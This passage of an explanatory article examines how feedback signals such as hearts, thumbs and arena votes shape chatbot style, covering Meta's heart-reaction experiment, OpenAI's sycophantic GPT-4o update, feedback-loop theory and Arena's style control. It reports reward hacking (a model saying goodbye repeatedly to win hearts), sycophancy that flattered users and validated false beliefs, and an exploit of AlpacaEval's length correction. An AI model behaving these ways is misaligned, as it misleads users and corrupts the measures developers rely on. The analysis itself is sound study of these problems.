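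Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that the helpfulness model predicts the baseline's answer would win about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% against the moderate version. By this measure, the drop in helpfulness was modest, though it grew with the weight on hearts.

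The clearest changes were in manner. The retrained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers barely changed. Their replies also started to close conversations. Both models' replies contained about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the baseline's. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with a goodbye each time.

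This is a case of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward through features that do not serve the reward's purpose. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people gave hearts when they were leaving. The model could say goodbye without first having a conversation that merited a heart.

If "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart in the live test, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 percentage points of the 28% rise. The rest presumably came from the cheerful tone, other ways of closing a conversation, and perhaps some answers that people found better. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may itself be useful.

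The researchers reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled and its follow-up questions had halved, so the same behavior was already developing.

The 28% gain was in hearts, which is what training optimised for. The hearts came from real people in a randomised test, so Meta did succeed in getting more of them. To show that users were better off, Meta would have needed a measure that wasn't used in training, such as whether users solved their problem. The helpfulness score, which fell, isn't such a measure because all three versions were also trained on it.

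### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, to all users. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

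The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, along with fresher training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

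OpenAI released the model after automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

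By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, it also announced a sycophancy test in the release process, an optional early trial for users, and a commitment to block a release over the model's behaviour even when live tests look good.

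Later reporting makes the promise about long-term satisfaction look less reassuring. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the live test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. Return visits are a common measure of lasting satisfaction, and here they favored the same version as the clicks did. A test of a few weeks might therefore have wrongly favored HH too.

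The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The same investigation reports that OpenAI later found it had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Going back to the earlier version did not fully fix the problem, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

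GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to value the user reactions that had misled it.

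The episode is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's experiment. Meta changed one weight and kept the others fixed, while OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test with the thumbs reward removed. The backlash doesn't measure typical opinion either, because people who post complaints online are self-selected, as are people who press feedback buttons. The episode is better evidence about release decisions, since favourable clicks, return visits and automated tests all supported a release that OpenAI withdrew within days.

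### Later evidence from Claude and Meta

Sharma and colleagues found a similar tension in Claude's thumbs data. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In some of the most serious cases, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or written every message a user sent to a partner. Ratings were below average when users had sent such messages and then shown regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably without realising it.

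These comparisons do not show that users would have preferred the distorting answer to a better one, since each user saw only one. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of problematic answers. Careful training data may therefore remove some of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although the prompts were artificial and the classifier was noisy.

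Meta has since used live reactions more cautiously in at least one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team based the main reward on trained annotators' choices because it found that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It tried five such signals, including hearts, and kept two to help select training answers. These were the predicted chances that a user would press thumbs-up and that the user would send another message within ten minutes.

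Rewarding a model when users continue could encourage the follow-up questions that became rarer when Meta trained on heart reactions. Neither tendency is much evidence of quality, so a model's style may depend on which reaction its developer counts. Partly for this reason, the team also tracked emojis, length and stock phrases in the answers that its selection process favoured.

Live tests did catch one failure that the reward model had missed. The reward model scored the model's twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, but in a week-long live test the average engagement of active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning. Measuring engagement in a live test catches a model that has learned to score well on the reward model without pleasing people, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because people came back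 for it.

### Correcting for who responds

A developer who knows that clicks come from an unusual minority could try to correct for it. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from a standard survey method. They group conversations by topic, work out the approval rate within each topic, and weight it by the topic's share of all conversations instead of its share of clicks:

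$$\hat{Q}=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\times\frac{y_c}{m_c}$$

For each topic $c$, $n_c$ is the number of conversations, $m_c$ the number with a rating and $y_c$ the number with a thumbs-up. $N$ is the total number of conversations.

Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 conversations about code and 5,000 about relationships, each with a different user. It satisfies 70% of the code users, and 1% of all code users click a feedback button, which gives 35 thumbs-up out of 50 clicks. It satisfies 90% of the relationship users, and 4% of all relationship users click, which gives 180 out of 200. The combined approval rate is 215 out of 250, or 86%, which is too high because most clicks come from relationship conversations. Weighting the two topics equally gives the correct figure of 80%.

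Reweighting by topic works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to click. They were not in the example with the warm closings, and if that pattern held in every topic, reweighting would leave the misleading 44% and 62% unchanged. Using finer topics helps only if it separates people who click readily from people who don't.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method in a simulation, because in a live product researchers can't see how satisfied users were if they gave no feedback. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped those that fitted none, almost half of them. Simulated users then rated some of the answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

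In the simulation, about 62% of the answers were good, but the plain approval rate was 26%. Two forms of topic reweighting raised the estimate to 36% and 38%, which still left most of the error. Adding rough expectations about how often each group clicks raised it to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval included the true value in all 50 repeats, but it is too wide to detect most differences between two versions of a chatbot.

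Reweighting fails without such outside knowledge because there are too many unknowns. For each topic, the developer sees how many people pressed thumbs-up and how many pressed thumbs-down. These two numbers have to determine three others, namely the share of satisfied users and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The 160 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down from the warmer chatbot, for example, fit all of these explanations equally well:

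| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

Collecting more clicks of the same kind would make the two counts more precise but would not show which row is right. A more elaborate statistical model doesn't help by itself either. A model that let click rates vary by topic, with only weak prior assumptions about them, estimated 30%. Another that assumed the two click rates were the same in every topic overshot, estimating 85%.

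The result depends heavily on where the outside knowledge comes from. In the simulation, the researchers had set their expectations to roughly match how the simulated users behaved on average. When they made dissatisfied users no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, simple reweighting was almost exactly right, while the version with outside knowledge was off by 12.5 percentage points.

For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the click rates from the developer's own counts by assuming that about half of all conversations go well. For the warmer chatbot, this gives exactly the rates in the 50% row of the table, so the method just returns the share it assumed. They argue that the expectations are loose enough to allow for such errors. Looser expectations do widen the interval, but the developer still can't tell where in it the true value lies.

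They also recommend setting the rates once and reusing them for later models as long as the buttons stay the same. But a change in writing style could make those rates wrong. Dissatisfied users were five times as likely to click as satisfied ones before the warm closings were added, and only two and a half times as likely afterwards. A developer still using the old ratio would wrongly conclude that quality had risen from 80% to 89%.

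Having people judge a random sample of all conversations, including those where the user didn't click, is a safer source of outside knowledge. Morandi and Viswanathan propose using a small sample like this to check their estimates. If 80% of conversations are good, a sample of 400 would usually give a figure within about 4 percentage points of that. The people judging could still favour polished prose, but the result would no longer depend on which users chose to click.

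### What users know that AI judges miss

An AI judge can rate every answer, but it has to guess things that users know, such as what they meant by a question and whether the advice worked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether that knowledge matters and whether an AI judge can recognise its effects.

Researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, many of them about code or mathematics. One error shortened a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the problem and once without. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without. On 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to something, the figures were 89% and 70%.

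The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision with the comment had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. Otherwise it declared a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong. Revisions made without a comment contained more changes to tone, concision and formatting, which seem to have influenced its choices. A developer who relied on such a judge could end up training a model on answers that had been restyled but were still wrong.

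The 34% figure is less certain than the finding that the judge missed almost half of the corrections to planted errors. An AI model labeled whether each revision had solved the user's problem, and its labels agreed strongly with a human check on the planted errors but only weakly on real conversations.

Most of these comments were far more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the researchers told the model only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down means. Gemini 3 Flash then fixed 89.7% of the errors, compared with 86.3% with no feedback. A weaker model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.2% to 59.5%. Even a single bit of feedback can help, at least when it is accurate, as it always was in this test. The models only revised answers on the spot, and the researchers did not test whether training on such feedback produces a better model.

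Detailed comments are scarce and not always relevant to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only about 48% of the objections in real conversations as relevant to everyone who asked the same question. The others reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan pasta recipe. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users about what kept them from giving feedback and built an interface that made commenting easier. In a trial with 20 people, it drew more frequent and more useful feedback than the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

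Chatbot makers can also look for feedback in what users type next. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in developers' follow-up messages. It found a signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating, and its labels matched human ones in 75% of a checked sample. Nearly all of these signals were complaints. A third of the conversations ended after one message, so the method can't tell whether those developers got a perfect answer or gave up.

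## What happens over repeated rounds of training

Meta's test with heart reactions covered a single round of training. Developers often run several, and the model trained in one round can write the answers that raters compare in the next. The effects of a slight preference for one style can therefore accumulate.

### A slight preference over ten rounds

Suppose a model writes some answers in a polished style and others in a plain style, with the same information in both. Raters see two answers at a time. When one is polished and the other plain, they pick the polished one 60% of the time. The next model learns to imitate the answers they picked.

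Let $p$ be the share of polished answers. Both answers in a pair are polished with probability $p^2$, and then a polished answer is bound to win. The pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the polished answer wins 60% of those pairs. The share in the next round is therefore

$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 0.6\times 2p(1-p) = p(1.2-0.2p)$$

If a model starts with 50% of its answers in the style raters prefer, that share rises to 55%, 60% and 65% over the first three rounds and reaches 89% after ten. The increases shrink because pairs with one answer in each style become rarer, falling from half of all pairs to about a fifth. But the share keeps rising, and plain answers eventually disappear.

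The change would be hard to notice by comparing each model only with the one before it. In this example, a newer model's win rate against an older one is 50% plus a tenth of the difference between their shares of polished answers. The second model would beat the first 50.5% of the time, which looks like a tie. After ten rounds, the model would beat the original about 54% of the time, although its answers contained nothing new.

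Reference data, meaning training text from outside the loop, can stop the drift. If it makes up 20% of each round's training data and is split evenly between the styles, the formula becomes

$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\times p(1.2-0.2p)$$

The share now settles at about 68%. A model that starts at 50% rises to that level, and one that starts at 95% falls to it. Other amounts of reference data give other resting points:

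| Reference data in each round | Polished share settles at |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |

The result also depends on how much of the reference data is polished. If 70% of it were, a 20% dose would hold the polished share at 82% instead of 68%. Reference data could become that polished if a developer keeps collecting new human writing while people increasingly write with chatbots.

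### When tastes stay fixed

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general version of this result. In its setting, a model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one according to an extended Bradley–Terry rule, and the next model exactly reproduces the distribution of picked answers. The example above is the case with two candidates and a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$ (about 0.41).

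They showed that the average of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is an answer's reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$. The average therefore rises fastest when the answers differ a lot in appeal, and it stops rising only when all the remaining answers are equally appealing. Any type of answer that falls short of the top reward eventually disappears, even if raters only slightly disfavour it.

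The share of polished answers grows faster when raters choose from more candidates. With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a polished answer by 1.5, and ten rounds raise the share from 50% to 98% instead of 89%. In that limit, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one RLHF run with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1/t$. The earlier RLHF calculation, in which a 55% preference led to 88% polished answers, used a $\beta$ of 0.1. With the same 55% preference, ten rounds of selection from a large pool would also lead to 88%, without any penalty.

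Selection can also favour a feature that nobody meant to select. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own output, starting from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and frogs. They simulated selection by favouring images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class. Its confidence was higher for some classes than others, so the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. Raters who wanted only clear answers could likewise indirectly favour a particular cadence if clear answers tended to have it.

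When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced. The average confidence score still rose before levelling off, so this reference data limited the side effect without cancelling the selection. Ferbach and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far such a model can move from its reference data, but the proof applies only if selected answers make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which means under half with two candidates and under a quarter with four. The two-style model settles even when selected answers make up 80% of the data, so the loop can be stable well outside the range the proof covers.

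### When tastes follow the model

Raters' tastes may also change as they read more AI writing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this possibility to the theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They describe each answer $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how formal or humorous it is, and the raters' taste by a corresponding list $w$. An answer gets a higher reward when the two lists match more closely. Two equations then update the model and the taste in turn.

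The first gives the share of each kind of answer in the next model's output:

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = \eta\,H(x)\,p(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from selected model answers, and the rest is reference data. The factor $H(x)$ is above 1 for answers that raters pick more often than the model produces them, and below 1 for the others. For polished answers in the two-style example, $H(x)$ is $1.2-0.2p$.

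The second equation moves the raters' taste towards what the new model writes:

$$w_{\text{next}} = w + \alpha\,(\bar\varphi_{\text{next}} - w)$$

The term $\bar\varphi_{\text{next}}$ is the average of the features in the new model's answers, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly raters' tastes change. When $\alpha$ is 0, their tastes stay fixed, and when it is 1, they like whatever they saw last.

Raters who start with no preference can develop one if their taste drifts towards what the model writes. Suppose a model happens to write 60% polished answers and raters initially like the polished and plain styles equally. If their taste stayed fixed, the polished share would stay at 60%. Suppose instead that their taste moves a tenth of the way towards the model's output in each round, and that raters who saw only polished answers for long enough would come to choose the polished answer in 73% of mixed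 pairs. The two equations then give a polished share of 69% after ten rounds and 92% after twenty, when raters prefer the polished answer in 62% of mixed pairs. If the model had started with 40% polished answers, the plain style would have taken over instead.

Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They proved that, without reference data, a type of answer with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the raters' taste will take over completely. For styles with no features in common, the proof requires that the leading style already make up at least 87.5% of the output and that the raters' taste already be close to it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a dominant style stays dominant, but it leaves largely open whether a small early lead grows into a large one, as happens in the example above.

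### How much reference data is enough

With enough reference data, the starting point stops mattering. Wei and colleagues proved that the model and the raters' taste converge on a single outcome whenever

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$$

The two constants measure how strongly the next model can respond to a change in the current model ($L_p$) and to a change in taste ($L_w$). Both depend only on $\tau$, which sets how closely raters' choices follow their tastes:

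$$L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The condition guarantees stability, but it is far too strict to use in practice. With $\tau$ at 1, it requires about 99.7% of the training data to be reference data. Even when raters choose almost at random, it requires 83%, although random choices don't favor any style. With $\tau$ at 5, the value in the paper's main experiments, it allows fewer than one training example in ten billion to come from the model.

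Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, using a simulated rater that initially favoured only planes. When the generator was trained only on images the rater selected, the share of planes in its output rose from about 10% to more than 95%. A rater that initially favoured cats shifted the output towards cats instead. When 90% of the training data was reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes.

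This supports the theorem less strongly than it seems to, because the simulated taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, the original taste still accounted for 82% of the current one. The experiment shows that reference data can keep a model stable against raters with strong opinions, but it barely tests whether the raters' opinions converge too. When the researchers made taste move 30% of the way in each round, lock-in took longer because the early output was still a mix of classes. This weakened the rater's preference for planes until planes became common enough to strengthen it again.

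A smaller test used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and news texts on four topics. With a simulated preference for sport and no reference data, sport made up more than 90% of the output within ten rounds. As in the earlier test, adding reference data limited this growth. But GPT-2 did not reproduce its training mix faithfully. Even when it trained only on an equal mix of topics, its output was uneven, and each topic's share fluctuated between rounds. The test also tracked topics, which are easier to tell apart than writing styles. Wei and colleagues work through an example with five styles, in which users who like casual text drive out poetic and technical writing, but they did not test it experimentally.

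Less reference data can be enough if it targets what is scarce. In one image test, the goal was to keep each of four scarce classes at 8% of the output or more. Reference data spread evenly over all ten classes left them at about 6% to 8%, even when it made up half of the training data. Reference data concentrated on the scarce classes kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the training data. A developer worried about losing plain answers could likewise add more plain answers rather than more human text of every kind.

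### When models learn from one another

Chatbots also train on text from other chatbots, whose users may have different tastes. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that learn from each other's selected output. It proves that both models stabilize if each uses enough real data. But training one model on more human-selected examples can leave it further from what its own users want.

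The researchers tested this with two image generators, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool ones. At first, half of each model's training data was real and half was selected output. They then added 2,000 selected examples to the first model's 8,000. The extra examples brought the model closer to its users' taste as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. Above that share, they made the fit worse, because many of them reflected the other users' taste.

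Zhang and colleagues also ran a language experiment, but it paired a summarising model with a paraphrasing one and did not test two competing styles. For a chatbot developer, the result is mainly a reason to record where selected answers came from and who selected them, because "users preferred this" is ambiguous when the users were another product's.

### What the theory leaves out

The basic theory of selection leaves out RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Over many rounds, the penalty's effect depends on which model it is measured from. In the RLHF calculation with a 55% preference, the polished share reaches 88% in the first round. If every later round measures the penalty from the original model, the share stays at 88%. If each round measures it from the previous model, the odds multiply again and the share reaches 98% in the second round. A developer can therefore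 stop this kind of drift without any reference data by always measuring the penalty from the original model.

The basic theory also assumes that all raters share the same taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead alternated between two competing preferences when selecting synthetic data. They proved that if the two preferences are different enough, the model settles on a stable mixture of the outputs each one favors, even without reference data. As the preferences overlap less, each one's weight in the mixture approaches its share of the selections.

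The proof assumes a large pool of candidates, and the two-style example shows why that matters. Suppose 60% of raters always pick the polished answer and 40% always pick the plain one. If they judge pairs, the formula is the same as before and plain answers eventually disappear, because a rater who wants a plain answer can't choose one when both are polished. If each rater picks from three answers, the polished share settles at 80%. With four answers it settles at about 68%, and with a very large number at 60%.

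Extra candidate answers speed up the drift when all raters share the same mild preference, but they help preserve plain answers when a minority of raters consistently prefers them. Either situation could produce a 60% win rate for the chatbot's style when it is paired with a plain answer, so a developer has to check whether the same raters keep choosing the plain answers.

A minority taste may need nearly equal weight to survive. When Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator with two preferences for different classes, an even split kept the output about as varied as an equal mix of three classes. A 40–60 split reduced this to about two classes, and with a 30–70 split the output was almost all one class. They also trained GPT-2 with two conflicting targets for answer length, and the lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

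In the theory, the next model only imitates the winning answers, but real training with RLHF or DPO also makes losing answers less likely. The theory also leaves out the mistakes a reward model makes about people's tastes, and these mistakes can add to the drift.

### Do people come to like AI style?

Raters' tastes don't have to change to produce a feedback loop. If their tastes also drift towards AI style, later ratings become a poor check on earlier ones, because the raters have changed along with the model. Most of the evidence for such a drift is about what people write, which may differ from what they like to read.

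AI-associated words have become more common in news articles. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most in each language and counted them in news articles. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The change ranged from a 33% fall in Persian to an 89% rise in Romanian, with a 25.5% rise in English.

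These figures don't show why the words spread. Journalists may have picked them up from chatbots, or chatbots may have written parts of the articles. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed over time, and some of the words were already slowly spreading before ChatGPT. Speech is better evidence that people themselves have changed, because people can't paste chatbot text into a spontaneous conversation. Juzek cites two studies that found a shift towards AI-preferred words in spoken English, including unscripted speech. Still, people can pick up a word without judging it better than the alternatives.

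Juzek, drawing on research into the "mere exposure effect", suggests that repeated exposure makes the words familiar, easier to process and therefore more acceptable. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated made-up words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. The effect makes a drift in taste plausible, but it may not fully apply to phrases that chatbots often use. Made-up words start with no meaning or reputation, whereas people see chatbot phrases in text they read for its content, and many readers have learned to associate those phrases with machines.

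Evidence from research papers points the other way. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology and found it seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the study's researchers then judged individual uses without knowing the year. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, compared with about one in ten from 2026. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but each found at least one in about half of the 2026 papers.

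*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* shows that a style can spread among writers while some readers in the same field are tired of it. However, two researchers who set out to study an irritating phrase are not typical readers, and the study did not track whether their own tastes had changed. The paper also found that raters in public preference datasets, some of them AI judges, tend to favour answers that use the construction. Its explanation is that a contrast can look precise in a single answer and become tiresome only when repeated. Raters who compare two short answers don't see the repetition, so they can't penalise the model for it.

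Writers may also keep wording they wouldn't have chosen. In the political-writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people usually left the AI's version unedited. Among the 2026 language-technology papers with several versions, "rather than" was slightly more common in the latest version than in the first. Keeping a phrase takes no effort, so it is weak evidence that the writer likes the phrase.

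None of these studies showed people the same pairs of answers at different times, or varied how much AI writing people read and then compared their choices, so Wei's second equation remains an assumption. It could even have the wrong sign. If raters tired of polish as it became common, and had no preference either way by the time it made up 80% of answers, its share in the two-style model would stop rising at that point, even without reference data.

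### What to check between rounds

A developer can test whether raters' tastes are changing by asking them to judge the same pairs of old answers in every round. Because the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in the results must come from the raters or from how they do the task. The set should include pairs with the same content in different styles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in how often raters prefer the polished answer, the developer needs about 1,500 independent judgements in each round. Detecting a rise to 70% takes about 350.

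The old answers are also useful for comparison with those of later models. In the two-style example, each new model seemed to tie with the one before it, and the gain from style was visible only when a new model was compared with the original.

If raters' preferences do change, comparing them with a second group who have had little exposure to AI writing can help explain why. The two groups probably differ in age, work and education, so a change in the gap between their preferences is more informative than the gap at any one time. If regular raters come to favour polish and the low-exposure group doesn't, exposure is a likely cause. If both groups change by the same amount, the cause may be new instructions or a new interface. People with little exposure will become harder to recruit as AI phrasing spreads through the news and everyday speech.

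A developer can find where in the loop style changes by using a fixed set of prompts and measuring length, formatting and common phrases in the candidate answers, the answers raters picked, and the next model's output. Suppose 50% of the candidates are polished, compared with 55% of the picked answers and 70% of the next model's output. The raters' choices then account for 5 points of the 20-point rise, and training accounts for the other 15. It also helps to track the share of pairs whose two answers still differ in style.

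A model can replace one phrase with another that expresses the same habit, so tracking a short list of suspicious phrases isn't enough. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, GPT-6-sol wrote papers based on the abstracts of 2019 papers, then revised them after a critical review. With revision, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, but contrasts of the form "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, so a developer tracking only "rather than" would have recorded an improvement.

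Juzek's method finds a model's overused words without a hand-picked list. The model continues the first half of a human-written sentence, and a program compares its word choices with those in the real second half. Across 100,000 English sentences, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. The rankings of overused words from GPT-4.1 mini and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.46, so each developer needs to make its own list. Repeating the test with the same human sentences after every training round would reveal new habits as well as known ones.

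## Adjusting votes for style with statistics

The operators of public chatbot rankings collect votes on ordinary answers, in which style and content vary together. They can't rerun each vote with plainer wording, but they can measure each answer's length and amount of formatting. Style control uses those measurements to estimate how the models would rank if their answers matched in style.

### How style control works

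The adjustment starts with a record of votes, in which each row lists two models and the winner. For every answer, a program counts each chosen feature, such as pieces of bold text. It subtracts answer B's count from answer A's, then divides by the standard deviation of that difference across all the votes. This makes features with very different scales, such as words and headings, comparable. The result, $z$, is 0 when the two counts are equal and 1 when A's count is one standard deviation higher than B's.

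The operator then adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Each model has a strength $\beta$, and each of the $k$ style features has a weight $\gamma$. A logistic regression finds the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which is the same as setting every style difference to zero. The strengths are usually converted to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

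Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a lead of 70 points. Its answers contain 1.5 standard deviations more bold text than the rival's. If each standard deviation raises the odds of winning by 19%, the odds without that difference are

$$\frac{1.5}{1.19^{1.5}}\approx 1.16$$

The adjusted win rate is therefore about 54%, and the lead shrinks to 25 points.

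The 19% can only be estimated from votes in which the difference in bold text varied. If the model won 60% of the time when it used 1.5 standard deviations more bold text and 54% when the two answers used the same amount, the weight could be calculated from those two rates. If it always used 1.5 standard deviations more, it would be impossible to tell from votes between these two models how much of the lead came from bold text, and the estimate would have to come from votes involving other models.

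### From length to tone

An early version of this method corrected an AI judge's results for answer length. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily change the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

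Their regression has one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. The length term levels off for large differences, because an extra paragraph matters less when an answer is already much longer than the other. Setting this term to zero narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The concise answers still did worse, perhaps because they had lost useful information, although the model had been told to keep everything necessary.

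The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Even if it isn't, it shows only that the judge became more like human voters, who also prefer longer answers.

A developer can exploit the correction for length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the doctored answers' win rate from 3.7% before adjustment to 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of the length weight reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

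Chatbot Arena, the public voting site now called Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. In August 2024 its operators at the research group LMSYS added four features to the ranking model: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, they divided the difference between the two answers on each feature by the answers' combined total, then standardised the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

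Length had the largest weight, 0.249, which means the odds of winning were 28% higher for each standard deviation of extra length. The weights for lists, headings and bold text ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a newer ranking built on the same method, the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

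In 2025 Arena also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the answers, which it called "sentiment control". A Gemini model rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so part of the advantage may come from better models also writing more cheerful answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them for fun ("Roast me") and voting for the one that does. Adjusting for tone in those cases takes credit away from a model that followed instructions.

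### The French compar:IA study

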